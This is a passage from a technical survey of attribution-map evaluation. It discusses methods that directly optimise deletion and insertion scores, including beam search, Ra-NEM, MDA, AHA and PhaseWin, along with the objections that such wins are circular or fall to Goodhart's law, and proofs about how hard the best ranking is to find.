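The three-feature model shows why the search keeps several candidates. A search for the lowest deletion score that keeps only one candidate first removes C, because that lowers the output to 0.7, while removing A or B leaves it at 0.9. It ends with the ranking C, A, B and a score of 0.60. A search that keeps two candidates also retains A. Removing B next lowers the output to 0.2, and the search ends with the best ranking, A, B, C, which scores 0.525. Even a search that keeps many candidates can discard the beginning of the best ranking, so the ranking it returns may not be the best possible.

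Zhou and Shah tested the search on a version of RoBERTa, a language model, that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They compared it with five other methods. Besides LIME and occlusion, these were SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, the plain gradient, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from an empty input to the real one. The table includes four further measures that the search did not optimise:

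| Explanation | Combined score (higher is better) | Decisions changed by removing the top word (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the decision changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
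| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

The beam search clearly did best on the score it optimised and on each half of that score, with a comprehensiveness of 0.740 against 0.682 for LIME and a sufficiency of 0.020 against 0.033. It was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds per sentence against 4.75. A search that kept only one candidate took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.697. This answers the practical objection that the best ranking is too hard to find. For sentences of this length, even a crude search finds better rankings than methods that do not aim at the score.

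### Whether the search only exploits the test

A more serious objection is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah distinguish two ways this could happen. The search might exploit the score's formula, in which case it should do badly on related measures. Or it might exploit the model, by giving a high rank to a word whose removal happens to disrupt the network's prediction for one incomplete sentence.

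The four measures on the right of the table address the formula. The search came first on the share of words removed before the decision changes. This measure is the most similar to what the search optimised, since both involve removing words in ranked order and checking how the output changes. The search lost on the other three. Occlusion and LIME did better on removing the top word, though only by 1.4 and 0.5 percentage points, and also on the deletion rank correlation, where LIME's lead was larger. Occlusion was bound to come first on both because it scores each word by the effect of removing it, which is the effect both measures use.

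On the insertion rank correlation, the search came fifth of seven and a random ranking came first. This measure adds words from the least to the most important and gives a higher score the more steadily the output rises. Explanations conventionally rank words that count against the prediction lowest, so a good ranking adds those words first and the output falls before it rises. Random rankings avoid this dip on average. Zhou and Shah conclude that the measure is flawed. A measure on which random rankings beat every method is not a useful standard, so they have a reason to reject it beyond their own method's poor score, which would be a suspect reason on its own.

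The search came third on two measures, behind occlusion and LIME. A search that merely exploited the formula would probably have done much worse on them, so the result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the search is better in general. LIME is the better choice for someone who cares about either of those measures, and it has the second-best combined score.

To find out whether the search exploits the model, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks and sorted the words again. If a word mattered only at one exact point in the sequence, the score should collapse when the order changes. All methods got worse as the noise increased. The beam search worsened slightly faster than the others on comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed, but it still scored better than they did when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks, enough to swap many words in a sentence. Zhou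 and Shah see at most slight overfitting, and suggest that the search could also optimise for robustness to such noise. The test would detect a ranking that works in only one order, but not a word whose absence disrupts the model in almost any order, because that word keeps its effect when its neighbours in the ranking change places.

They also compared the explanations with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. An explainer that exploits quirks of the model should favour words with little sentiment. No method agreed closely with the ratings, but the beam search came second, behind LIME. This check assumes that the model relies mainly on sentiment words, which is plausible for an accurate sentiment classifier but is also the kind of thing an explanation is supposed to reveal. The search had mixed results in a further test on models trained to follow planted rules.

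Based on these tests, Zhou and Shah recommend the method to practitioners. They released it as a software package, solvex, which also handles images divided into regions and tables of data. They acknowledge that the method gives only a ranking, so a user cannot tell whether the top word matters slightly or much more than the next.

### Definitions and evaluations as the same thing

Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Any measure $Q$ defines an explanation, namely the one that maximises it. Conversely, any method $d$ for producing explanations defines a measure:

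$$Q_d(x,e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert.$$

An explanation scores higher on this measure the closer it is to the output of $d$. If $d$ were LIME, other methods would score well by resembling LIME, and LIME would always get the highest possible score of 0.

By this reasoning, only custom separates the notions that researchers use to produce explanations from those they use to judge them. The plain gradient serves only as a method, comprehensiveness and sufficiency serve mostly as tests, and occlusion is a method with two tests built on the same idea. Zhou and Shah suspect that nobody turned the popular tests into methods because people assumed the optimisation was intractable, and they show with a beam search that it is tractable.

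The duality answers the complaint that an evaluation must not also serve as a definition. But it also makes winning a test weaker evidence for a method, because every method wins some test. Zhou and Shah concede that using LIME as a test looks like circular reasoning, because it amounts to declaring LIME the best. If LIME's perfect score on the LIME test is no evidence for LIME, the beam search's high comprehensiveness cannot by itself be evidence for the beam search. The case for the beam search also needs a reason to think that comprehensiveness is a better notion of importance than closeness to LIME.

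One reason to prefer comprehensiveness to closeness to LIME is that comprehensiveness depends on what the model does when words are missing, while closeness to LIME depends on what another explainer does. Zhou and Shah write, however, that researchers have no formal way of saying whether one notion of explanation quality is superior to another. They propose judging explanations by demonstrable utility instead, meaning that an explanation should make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding spurious correlations during development, auditing a model for fairness or helping a person make a decision. They add that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with any of these.

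### Training a network to maximise the curves

A beam search has to be run again for every input, and an ordinary photograph with about 50,000 pixels is far too large for it. Møller and colleagues avoid both problems with Ra-NEM, published in October 2026. They reason, as Zhou and Shah do, that if faithfulness as the deletion and insertion curves measure it is desirable, then optimising the area under those curves is a principled way to produce good maps. Like Dabkowski and Gal, they train a second network that produces a map for any image in a single pass. This network takes the classifier's internal representations as input and leaves the classifier unchanged.

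Computing the whole area for every training image would take too many runs of the classifier. But the area is an average over all numbers of pixels $k$, and the average over a few randomly chosen values of $k$ is correct in expectation. For outputs between 0 and 1, Møller and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from $n$ random values in an image with $L$ pixels:

$$P\big[\,|\text{estimate} - \text{area}| > t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/L}\right).$$

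The bound requires about 185 values for 95 per cent confidence that the error is below 0.1, but Ra-NEM uses six. The estimate for a single image is therefore rough, but training uses thousands of images, so much of the noise cancels out.

Sorting causes a second difficulty. A slight change to the map usually leaves the set of the $k$ highest pixels as it was, so the training procedure gets no hint about which way to move. Møller and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel top-k trick. For each pixel $u$ with map value $a_u$, the program draws a random number $U_u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

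$$a_u + g_u, \qquad g_u = -\log(-\log U_u).$$

It keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest sums. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels one after another without replacement, where the chance of drawing each remaining pixel is proportional to $\exp(a_u)$. Pixels with high values are usually selected, and others are selected occasionally, so their effect can be seen too. Taking the largest sums requires only one sort, whereas an earlier technique drew the pixels one at a time, which is far too slow when $k$ can be 40,000.

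The classifier then receives an image in which every pixel is either fully present or fully replaced. To calculate the gradient, the program treats this hard choice as a smooth curve around the value of the $k$-th pixel. Training raises the probability of the predicted class on the kept pixels, with the removal operator picked at random from black, blur and noise. Training does not penalise the size or roughness of the map, so it needs none of the weights that complicated the older mask methods. It also has no separate term for making the output fall when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. In the three-feature model, the ranking with the best insertion score had the worst deletion score, so success on one test does not guarantee success on the other.

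### When one ranking can serve every size

Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest area also contains the best set of every size, provided that the model satisfies a condition they call monotonicity. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that preserves the output best. Monotonicity means

$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \quad \text{for every } n,$$

so the best larger set always contains the best smaller one.

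In the three-feature model, the condition holds for insertion. The best single feature to keep is A or B, and the best pair is that feature and C, so the ranking A, C, B gives the best result at every step. The condition fails for deletion. The best single feature to remove is C, which lowers the output to 0.7, but the best pair to remove is A and B, which lowers it to 0.2. No ranking can start with C and also have A and B as its first two features. The ranking with the best deletion score, A, B, C, does worse at the first step than a ranking that starts with C, but much better at the second.

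Møller and colleagues accept that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but reply that Ra-NEM does not need it, since training still searches for a ranking that does well over many set sizes. They also argue that anybody who publishes a single map assumes monotonicity, because otherwise each size would need a different map. A ranking does force its top sets to be nested. But if the model's best sets are not nested, the best-scoring ranking is a compromise between them, and its top 10 per cent of pixels need not be the most important 10 per cent, though a reader of the map would probably assume they are.

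### A win that was not automatic

Møller and colleagues evaluated Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers. Their measure is the insertion score with blur minus the deletion score with black pixels. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494. Next came Information Bottleneck Attribution with 0.455, a method that adds noise to find out how much information the classifier can do without. That average covers only three classifiers, because no version of the method exists for the vision transformer. On the same three, Ra-NEM averages 0.490, so it keeps its lead. The averages conceal large differences between classifiers:

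| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

NEMt, an earlier method from the same group, trains a network to draw small sufficient masks. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came only fifth, behind RISE, Information Bottleneck Attribution, Grad-CAM++ (a successor to Grad-CAM) and the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues, although the last of these do not aim at a full ranking. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes loses because it only predicts a map for a new image, whereas most of the other methods compute one from the classifier's output for that image.

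Ra-NEM's defeat on VGG16 shows that optimising a score does not guarantee winning on it. Even on ResNet50, the result depended on how closely the training followed the score. With two random sizes per image instead of six, Ra-NEM reached 0.560 and would have lost to RISE, and with eight it reached 0.617. Knowing that a method optimised the curves is therefore not enough to predict its rank, so the comparison does provide some information, mostly about how well the training worked on images that the mask network had not seen.

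Ra-NEM also did well on some measures that its training did not use directly. Its maps changed least when the input changed slightly, with a sensitivity of 0.152 against 0.189 for Information Bottleneck Attribution. This stability is useful, but an unfaithful map can have it too. Randomising the classifier's weights changed the maps almost completely, which shows that they depend on the classifier, as they should. On ResNet50, blacking out 16.8 per cent of the image was enough to change the prediction, against 24.2 per cent for RISE, though this measure is close to the deletion score and uses a removal operator from the training. Once trained, Ra-NEM takes 0.004 seconds per image and RISE almost 13, so a user who accepts the score gets a better average result in far less time.

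### Other methods that optimise the scores

Zhou and Shah's beam search directly optimised the text versions of the insertion and deletion scores in 2022, so Møller and colleagues are mistaken in stating that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly optimised the insertion or deletion curve. By October 2026, at least three groups had done so for images.

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, also present their method, MDA, as the first of its kind and overlook the beam search. MDA ranks the patches into which a vision transformer divides an image, 196 for a common model. It starts from a blurred image and repeatedly restores the patch that raises the output most, until the output reaches 90 per cent of its original value. It then ranks the remaining patches for deletion by starting from a black image and repeatedly adding the patch that keeps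 the output lowest, which fills the ranking from the bottom. To save time, it considers only candidates suggested by an existing explanation method. Finally, it sets the size of each value so that the map also does well on a variant of the scores that accounts for size.

On 5,000 images, MDA had an insertion score of 0.856, far above the 0.761 of the best rival. Its deletion score of 0.232 was only average, and the best rival had 0.196. Walker and colleagues explain this by the priority that MDA gives to insertion, and show on 100 images what happens when it pursues a single goal:

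| What MDA optimises | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | 0.888 | 0.501 |
| Deletion only | 0.710 | 0.151 |
| Both | 0.864 | 0.259 |

The version tuned to insertion has a deletion score more than three times as high as the version tuned to deletion. Tuning to each score gives very different rankings for the same images and model, which makes it hard to call the best-scoring explanation the right one. Part of the conflict may arise because the insertion test hides parts of the image with blur, while the deletion test uses black.

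In a passage on limitations, Walker and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for deletion and insertion scores can count as an advantage on any test that removes parts of the input. They point to a test that compares maps with hand-drawn outlines of the object, and call it unbiased because MDA does not optimise for it. MDA scored best on two of that test's three measures. But Walker and colleagues tuned MDA on the same test, choosing how widely its values spread over the object according to what scored best. The test also measures agreement with people, which a faithful map may lack.

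Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the deletion and insertion scores in *Learn to Rank*, six months before Ra-NEM appeared. Their method, AHA, replaces the hard ranking with a soft one. It compares each value in the map with evenly spaced target values, one for each rank, to build a table of how strongly each region belongs to each rank. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. Adding up the rows for the top $k$ ranks gives a mask with values between 0 and 1, and the loss is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score. The trained network needs one pass per image, and a user can improve the map with a few optimisation steps on that image.

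Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising individual pixels would let the network exploit fine artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier. So during training they rank square regions of varying size and position, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. These measures bring back some of the restrictions of the mask methods, even though the method optimises the scores directly.

They compared AHA with MDA and with TIS, which derives many masks from the transformer's own embeddings, weights them by the output they produce and does not optimise the scores. They used two protocols. MDA's own protocol has 5,000 images that the model classifies with high confidence, and uses blur for insertion and black for deletion. Their main protocol has 50,000 images and averages the results for black, grey and blur. The figures are insertion minus deletion scores for the same vision transformer:

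| Method | MDA's protocol | Main protocol of Schinagl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.756 | 0.527 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.473 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.456 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.496 |

Under MDA's protocol, all the methods that optimise the scores beat TIS. Under the other protocol, TIS beats both MDA and the basic version of AHA. The two protocols use different images and different removal operators, so the table cannot show which difference caused the reversal. It does show that "the explanation with the best score" has a fixed meaning only for a given protocol.

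Schinagl and colleagues are the most open about the overlap. They call deletion and insertion "proxy measures of explanation quality" and list their sensitivity to the replacement as a known weakness. They add further tests to show that their results are not an artefact of the training objective. AHA narrowly led TIS, by 0.555 to 0.543, on a removal test called ROAD, which fills gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels so that the shape of the mask reveals less. MDA remained ahead on the size-sensitive scores, which it optimises, and on the object outlines.

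In a separate demonstration, the experimenters retrained a classifier on pictures of sunglasses that all contained a small white circle, then applied an AHA network trained on the original classifier to the new one. The map first highlighted ordinary features of the class, then moved towards the circle during the extra optimisation steps. This is better evidence for optimising the score than another high score would be, because the experimenters had planted the circle. But the demonstration consists only of examples, with no success rate or comparison with other methods.

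Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, take the search for granted and try to make it cheaper. They build on a line of greedy methods that divide an image into regions and add one region at a time. For a set of regions $S$, the objective is

$$F(S) = f(\omega(x,S)) + 1 - f(\omega(x, N \setminus S)),$$

which is high if the regions alone preserve the output and the rest of the image does not. Ordinary greedy search tests every remaining region before each choice. PhaseWin tests them all once, accepts the best, discards the weakest and then retests only a small group of promising candidates before it starts the next round.

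Researchers had justified greedy search by a classic theorem, which guarantees a result close to the optimum if regions have diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Gu and colleagues prove that this objective lacks the property, except in the trivial case where the regions' effects simply add up. In the three-feature model, for example, adding B to the empty set raises the objective from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. Adding B after A raises it from 0.8 to 1.5, a gain of 0.7, because only then has the main evidence disappeared from the rest of the input. Gu and colleagues offer guarantees under different assumptions. Without such assumptions, a high score found by greedy search is not guaranteed to be the highest possible.

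On correctly classified images with the CLIP ViT-L/14 model, PhaseWin scored 0.799 on insertion with 872 runs of the model. Full greedy search scored 0.824 with 1,736 runs, and the best method without such a search scored 0.676. Gu and colleagues report similar patterns for object detection and image captions. They judge methods mainly by insertion and deletion, call these measures faithfulness, and describe greedy search as the "strongest raw optimizer" for the protocol. They attribute greedy search's success to the close fit between search and test, but do not treat that fit as a reason to discount the result.

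One measure in their comparison, $\mu$-fidelity, works differently from the others. It removes random sets of regions and measures whether the output falls in proportion to the importance the map gave them. On the same model, greedy search scored 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172. The plain gradient, whose insertion score was only 0.440, scored 0.188.

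## The objection that the win is circular

Critics call it circular to optimise a score and then report a win on it as evidence of faithfulness. Their objection has five steps:

1. A test result supports a claim only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false.
2. A method that searches for the best score will usually beat methods that do not, whether or not the score tracks faithfulness.
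3. So a better score does not by itself support the claim that the method's explanations are more faithful.
4. It supports that claim only together with a further premise, that a better score means a more faithful explanation.
5. The win gives no reason to believe this premise, because the developer assumed it when deciding what to optimise.

The reasoning becomes circular when a developer uses the score to select explanations and then offers the win itself as the reason to trust them. Computing the score is not circular, because the outputs are real measurements of the model, and neither is searching for a good score. A developer can also argue soundly from a high score to a faithful explanation, given separate grounds for thinking that the score tracks faithfulness.

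The objection is qualified with "usually" because a search can fail, as Ra-NEM did on VGG16. That loss showed only that the training had worked badly for one classifier. Nobody would treat it as evidence that the score does not track faithfulness, and by the same logic a win should not count as evidence that the score does.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which won the 2015 comparison by Samek and colleagues, does not use removal. One plausible explanation for its win is that the method and the test both picked up what the network used. For a method that has searched for the best score, a simpler explanation is that the search worked.

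### Three complaints under one name

The most common objection is that a method ranks first on the measures it was designed to optimise. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a clear case, because its objective, its choice of training examples and its test all rest on the same ten measures of faithfulness, including deletion and insertion. Guo and colleagues write the measures in a common notation and prove that a map meeting a certain condition would have the best possible value on all ten. They treat this ideal map as a substitute for the missing ground truth. To approximate it, they train a network to produce values that track the change in output when parts of the input are missing. The network also learns from maps made by existing methods, but only from those that do well enough on every measure. They then compare the network with existing methods on the same ten measures,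 over 12 tasks, and report that it has the highest overall faithfulness.

The proof also assumes that the ideal map exists. If removing one set of features changes the output more than removing another, such a map must give the first set a larger total value. The three-feature model has no such map. Removing C lowers the output by 0.2 and removing B does not lower it, so C needs a higher value than B. But removing A and B lowers the output by 0.7, and removing A and C lowers it by only 0.2, so B needs a higher value than C. If a model has redundant evidence, the "ground truth" may therefore not exist, in which case the network can only find a compromise between the measures.

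Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so evaluators who rely on it treat one attribution method's scores as the correct answer when judging another. A test that deletes a single word and records the change in output computes exactly the same thing as occlusion. They argue that a good result on such a test therefore shows only that a method resembles occlusion.

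They tried this out on a BERT language model that classifies sentences from film reviews. Besides occlusion, they used Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE, which scores a stretch of text by replacing all the other words with a filler token. These are the areas under the curve in three tests:

| Test | Occlusion | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the highest-ranked words (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
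| Replace the highest-ranked words with words that BERT considers likely (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Replace the lowest-ranked words with filler (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Each method wins the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can make any of the three come out best by choosing how to modify the text. This is slightly too strong for HEDGE, which came last in all four tests that changed the highest-ranked words and won only after Ju and colleagues changed both the replacement and the choice of words to replace. Whether occlusion or Marg won, however, depended only on the removal operator.

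For a linear model, algebra shows which method scores best under a given operator. If the output is $\sum_u w_u x_u$ and the operator sets features to zero, removing feature $u$ lowers the output by $w_u x_u$, so the best deletion ranking sorts the features by $w_u x_u$. If the operator adds random noise instead, the best ranking sorts them by $w_u$, the plain gradient, according to *Back to the Baseline* (2025). The operator is only one of the evaluator's choices. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three settings that anyone using a faithfulness measure has to choose.

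Still, a removal test is more than one attribution method among others, because the output after a deletion is a fact about the model. A test with many steps also differs from occlusion, which zeroes one feature at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) suggests that a method that directly measures the effect of zeroing features should in theory set the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests. That need not hold for occlusion, which misses the best deletion ranking in the three-feature model. Ju and colleagues do establish that evaluators need a reason for choosing one test over another, and that a method's success on the test cannot be that reason.

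Wang and Wang (2024) make a further complaint in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, writing that studies of the deletion score "fall into circular reasoning". To decide whether the score is sound, these studies look at how it treats well-known methods such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, which are the methods it is supposed to judge. ROAD's developers, for example, checked whether four chosen methods kept the same order when removal started from the most important pixels and when it started from the least important.

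The result of such a check can depend on which methods the researcher picks. When Wang and Wang switched the replacement between black, average colour and blur, the scores of the plain gradient and integrated gradients changed completely. Switching between black and blur mattered much less for Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, so someone who studied only Grad-CAM might conclude that the choice of replacement is a minor detail.

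This last complaint is the most serious for score-maximising methods, because a developer would look to validation studies for independent grounds to trust a score. Wang and Wang's solution is to search for the ranking with the best score and use it to study what raises the score. The objection does not apply to that use of optimisation, since it involves no claim that the winning ranking is faithful to anything beyond the effect of deletion.

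### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is a threat even to a score that normally tracks faithfulness, although Zhou and Shah found little sign of the problem in their beam search. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when the problem should arise. They look at the discrepancy between a measure and the true goal:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

Here $M$ is the score, where higher is better, $G$ is faithfulness, and $\xi$ is everything else that affects the score, such as the swirls and speckles in the early masks.

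Choosing among finished methods selects only weakly for a favourable $\xi$. If an evaluator compares ten methods built on principles unrelated to the score, the winner probably owes part of its lead to a lucky $\xi$. It is therefore likely to be less faithful than its score suggests, but it is still a sensible choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Evaluators can allow for it by discounting the winner's lead.

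A direct search considers far more candidates and looks for the most extreme one. It can produce rankings or masks unlike any that researchers had seen when they came to trust the score. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated, often with little or no warning. The tests of I-GOS without its roughness penalty look like an example, because the deletion score improved while the insertion score fell.

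El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, or how often very large values of $\xi$ occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three cases. Optimisation remains useful if extreme values are more common for the goal than for the discrepancy. As extreme discrepancies become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest-scoring candidates are mostly those with a large $\xi$. The theory does not establish which case applies to attribution maps. That depends on how much an artefact can improve the score compared with real evidence.

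Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far a score can rise without the explanations improving. They kept the explanations nearly the same and changed how the model responds to incomplete texts. A second network detected whether a text was complete. Complete texts went to the original model, so their predictions did not change. For incomplete texts, the program set the output to whatever would give the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original model.

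Score-maximising methods do not change the model, so Hsia and colleagues have not shown that these methods game the scores. But their experiment shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how a model treats incomplete texts, which can have little to do with how it treats complete ones. If an ordinary model also treats the two differently, a search over rankings can exploit the difference without anyone intending it.

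### What a score can certify

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the developer wants to conclude from the score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so evaluators can assess it only against a definite claim, and that an attribution map does not come with one. A highlighted region may mean that the output depends on that region, or that the region is enough to support the output. Developers use good scores to support at least four claims, and optimising the scores affects some of these claims more than others.

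The most modest claim is that removing a particular region with a particular operator lowers the output by a stated amount. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on both inputs. The check does not depend on how the developer found the region, so optimisation does not make the claim less reliable. However, a deletion score is an average over many removals and does not show the effect of any particular one. In the three-feature model, the ranking A, B, C has the best deletion score, yet removing A alone changes nothing. A developer who wants to make a claim about one region has to report the output with that region removed.

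It is much harder to show that no other region of the same size would lower the output more. Failing to find a better region proves this only if the search covered every alternative. Wang and Wang prove that finding the ranking with the lowest deletion score is NP-hard, so no known procedure finds it efficiently in every case. The developer needs a bound, which is a proof that no alternative can do better by more than a stated amount. Optimisation helps here, because a region that is still the best found after an extensive search is a more credible optimum than one highlighted by a gradient. However, even the best ranking may not contain the best region of every size, as in the three-feature model.

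Most people who look at an attribution map want to know whether the model relied on the highlighted region when it processed the original input. A deletion test compares the original with altered inputs, so using it to answer that question means assuming that the output fell because evidence was missing, and not because of something the mask added. This is easier to assume for a method that never used the masked outputs, because nothing in its design favours regions whose removal creates artefacts. A method that searches for low outputs will favour those regions whenever the artefacts lower the output.

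The same danger exists when a search tries to raise the output. In tests on six classifiers, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that masks optimised without constraints made the classifiers predict the target class in 93 to 100 per cent of cases even when the input was an all-black image. One of the paper's constrained versions cut the rate to 0.1 per cent or less, so the problem comes from unrestricted optimisation rather than from masks as such. A claim about what the model relied on therefore needs separate evidence that the mask works through the content of the input. Shanklin and colleagues note that one could set a stricter standard and call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. A test that records only outputs gives at most indirect evidence of that.

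Developers also claim that their method is better than another. If they mean that it scores better under a given protocol, a fair comparison establishes this, even if the method optimised the score. If they mean that it is more faithful, the comparison supports the claim only if the score is about equally trustworthy for both methods. When neither method optimises the score, its flaws may affect both to a similar degree, so the comparison can still be informative. When only one method optimises it, the flaws can work in that method's favour.

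With three optimisation steps per image, AHA beat TIS on both deletion and insertion, the scores it optimises, for Schinagl and colleagues' main vision transformer. One of their additional measures multiplies the image by the attribution map, so that areas with low values fade out, and counts how often the model becomes more confident. AHA's lead did not carry over to this measure. TIS was ahead by 45.6 to 42.3 per cent on the same transformer, and by only 48.4 to 47.9 on a second one. The measure depends on the size of the map's values, which deletion and insertion ignore, so it does not settle which method is more faithful.

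### When the score is what one wants

Defenders of score-maximising methods can reply that training for an objective and then testing on it is acceptable, provided that the objective is what one wants. Hsia and colleagues criticise the scores but agree on this point, writing that optimising a measure within the rules is not mere gaming and that encouraging such efforts is "the very purpose of a benchmark". Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in computer vision.

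For some purposes the deletion test measures exactly what one wants. An engineer might ask which small patch of a camera image would most damage a classifier's output if dirt on the lens blurred it. A search with a blur operator addresses this directly, and if blurring the patch confuses the classifier through an artefact, the engineer wants to know that too. In this case the discrepancy $\xi$ is zero, so Goodhart's law does not apply.

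Zhou and Shah themselves point out that the analogy with accuracy is limited, because evaluators test a classifier against labels it cannot see but hide nothing from an explainer. A classifier that has learnt only the quirks of its training images will do badly on the hidden labels. Beam search cannot fail in this way, because it computes the score itself before it returns a ranking.

The objection applies only partly to methods that train a network, such as AHA and Ra-NEM. Their developers test them on images that the network has not seen, so a good result shows that the network has learnt something general about getting good scores. But the new images still have no separate record of the right explanation. AHA's optional steps also optimise the deletion and insertion scores on the test image itself.

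The lack of a hidden answer is not always a problem. A delivery company can calculate the length of a route before it sends out the van, and it is not circular to say that the shortest route won, because a short route is what the company wanted. The counter-reply therefore applies only if the score stands in for something else. Developers who report deletion and insertion scores as evidence of faithfulness use them this way, so they need grounds independent of the scores for believing that the scores reflect faithfulness.

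Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give in the notice sent to a refused credit applicant. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues construct a measure of faithfulness that ranks all notices of a given length exactly as the procedure does. The procedure always comes first on this measure because of how the measure was built, so coming first cannot justify using the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues look for a justification in the notice's form, the rules on what it must disclose, and its purposes, such as discouraging discrimination and helping applicants correct errors.

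Experiments can investigate much of the remaining dispute. One open question is how far the maps from ordinary methods fall short of the best possible score, because a small gap would leave a search little to exploit. Another is whether the best-scoring masks change the output by removing and restoring evidence or by creating artefacts. A third is whether a method keeps its lead when the evaluator changes the removal operator or the measure, since a lead that comes from the quirks of one operator should disappear. Experimenters can also train a model to follow a planted rule and check whether the search finds it, because the correct answer is then hidden from the explainer.

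## How far existing methods fall short of the best possible score

If methods built on removing features always won removal tests, their wins would tell us nothing. Checking whether they do requires knowing the best score any ranking could reach, because comparing finished maps shows which scored highest but not how much higher a score was possible. Wang and Wang provided this reference point in 2024 with TRACE (short for "trajectory importance"), a procedure that searches for the best-scoring ranking of image patches. The popular attribution methods they tested fell far short of it. Extremal perturbations, the mask method of Fong and colleagues, usually scored below methods that do not search.

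### From maps to rankings

The scores depend only on the order of the patches, so Wang and Wang search the $t!$ possible rankings of $t$ patches instead of the infinitely many possible maps. Their main comparison divides each image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives about $6 \times 10^{62}$ rankings.

The search can minimise the deletion score, maximise the insertion score or maximise the difference between them. The difference is Zhou and Shah's combined score, except that Wang and Wang sum the gaps between the two curves instead of averaging them. Because they use the same removal operator for both curves, reversing a ranking flips the sign of the sum. The average over all rankings is therefore exactly zero, and a method that ranked patches at random would score about zero.

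### Why the best ranking is hard to find

Wang and Wang prove that finding the ranking with the lowest deletion score is NP-hard. Their proof uses the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They treat each patch as a city and choose a model whose successive outputs equal the lengths of the successive legs of the trip. A fast method for finding the best ranking would therefore also find the shortest trip, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

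This proof has a gap. The length of a leg depends on which city the salesman is leaving, but the model's output depends only on which patches are present. Suppose patches A and B are present and C comes next. The output must equal the distance from B to C if the order is A, B, C, but the distance from A to C if the order is B, A, C. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot produce two different outputs.

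The theorem is still true, because another hard problem fits. *Hardness and Approximation of Submodular Minimum Linear Ordering Problems* (2021) covers the general task of ordering items so that the sum of a function over the first item, the first two items and so on is as small as possible. Finding the best deletion ranking is a task of this kind. One special case, known to be NP-hard, is to place the nodes of a graph on a line so that the links between them have the smallest total length. Let $g(S)$ count the links between the nodes in $S$ and all the others. A link from place 3 to place 7 counts after places 3, 4, 5 and 6, which is four times, and four is also its length. If $\pi(u)$ is the place of node $u$, then

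$$\sum_{k} g(\text{first } k \text{ nodes}) = \sum_{\text{links }(u,v)} |\pi(u)-\pi(v)|.$$

A small neural network can compute $g$ from the pattern of present and absent features, so a procedure that quickly found the best deletion ranking for every model would also solve this problem.

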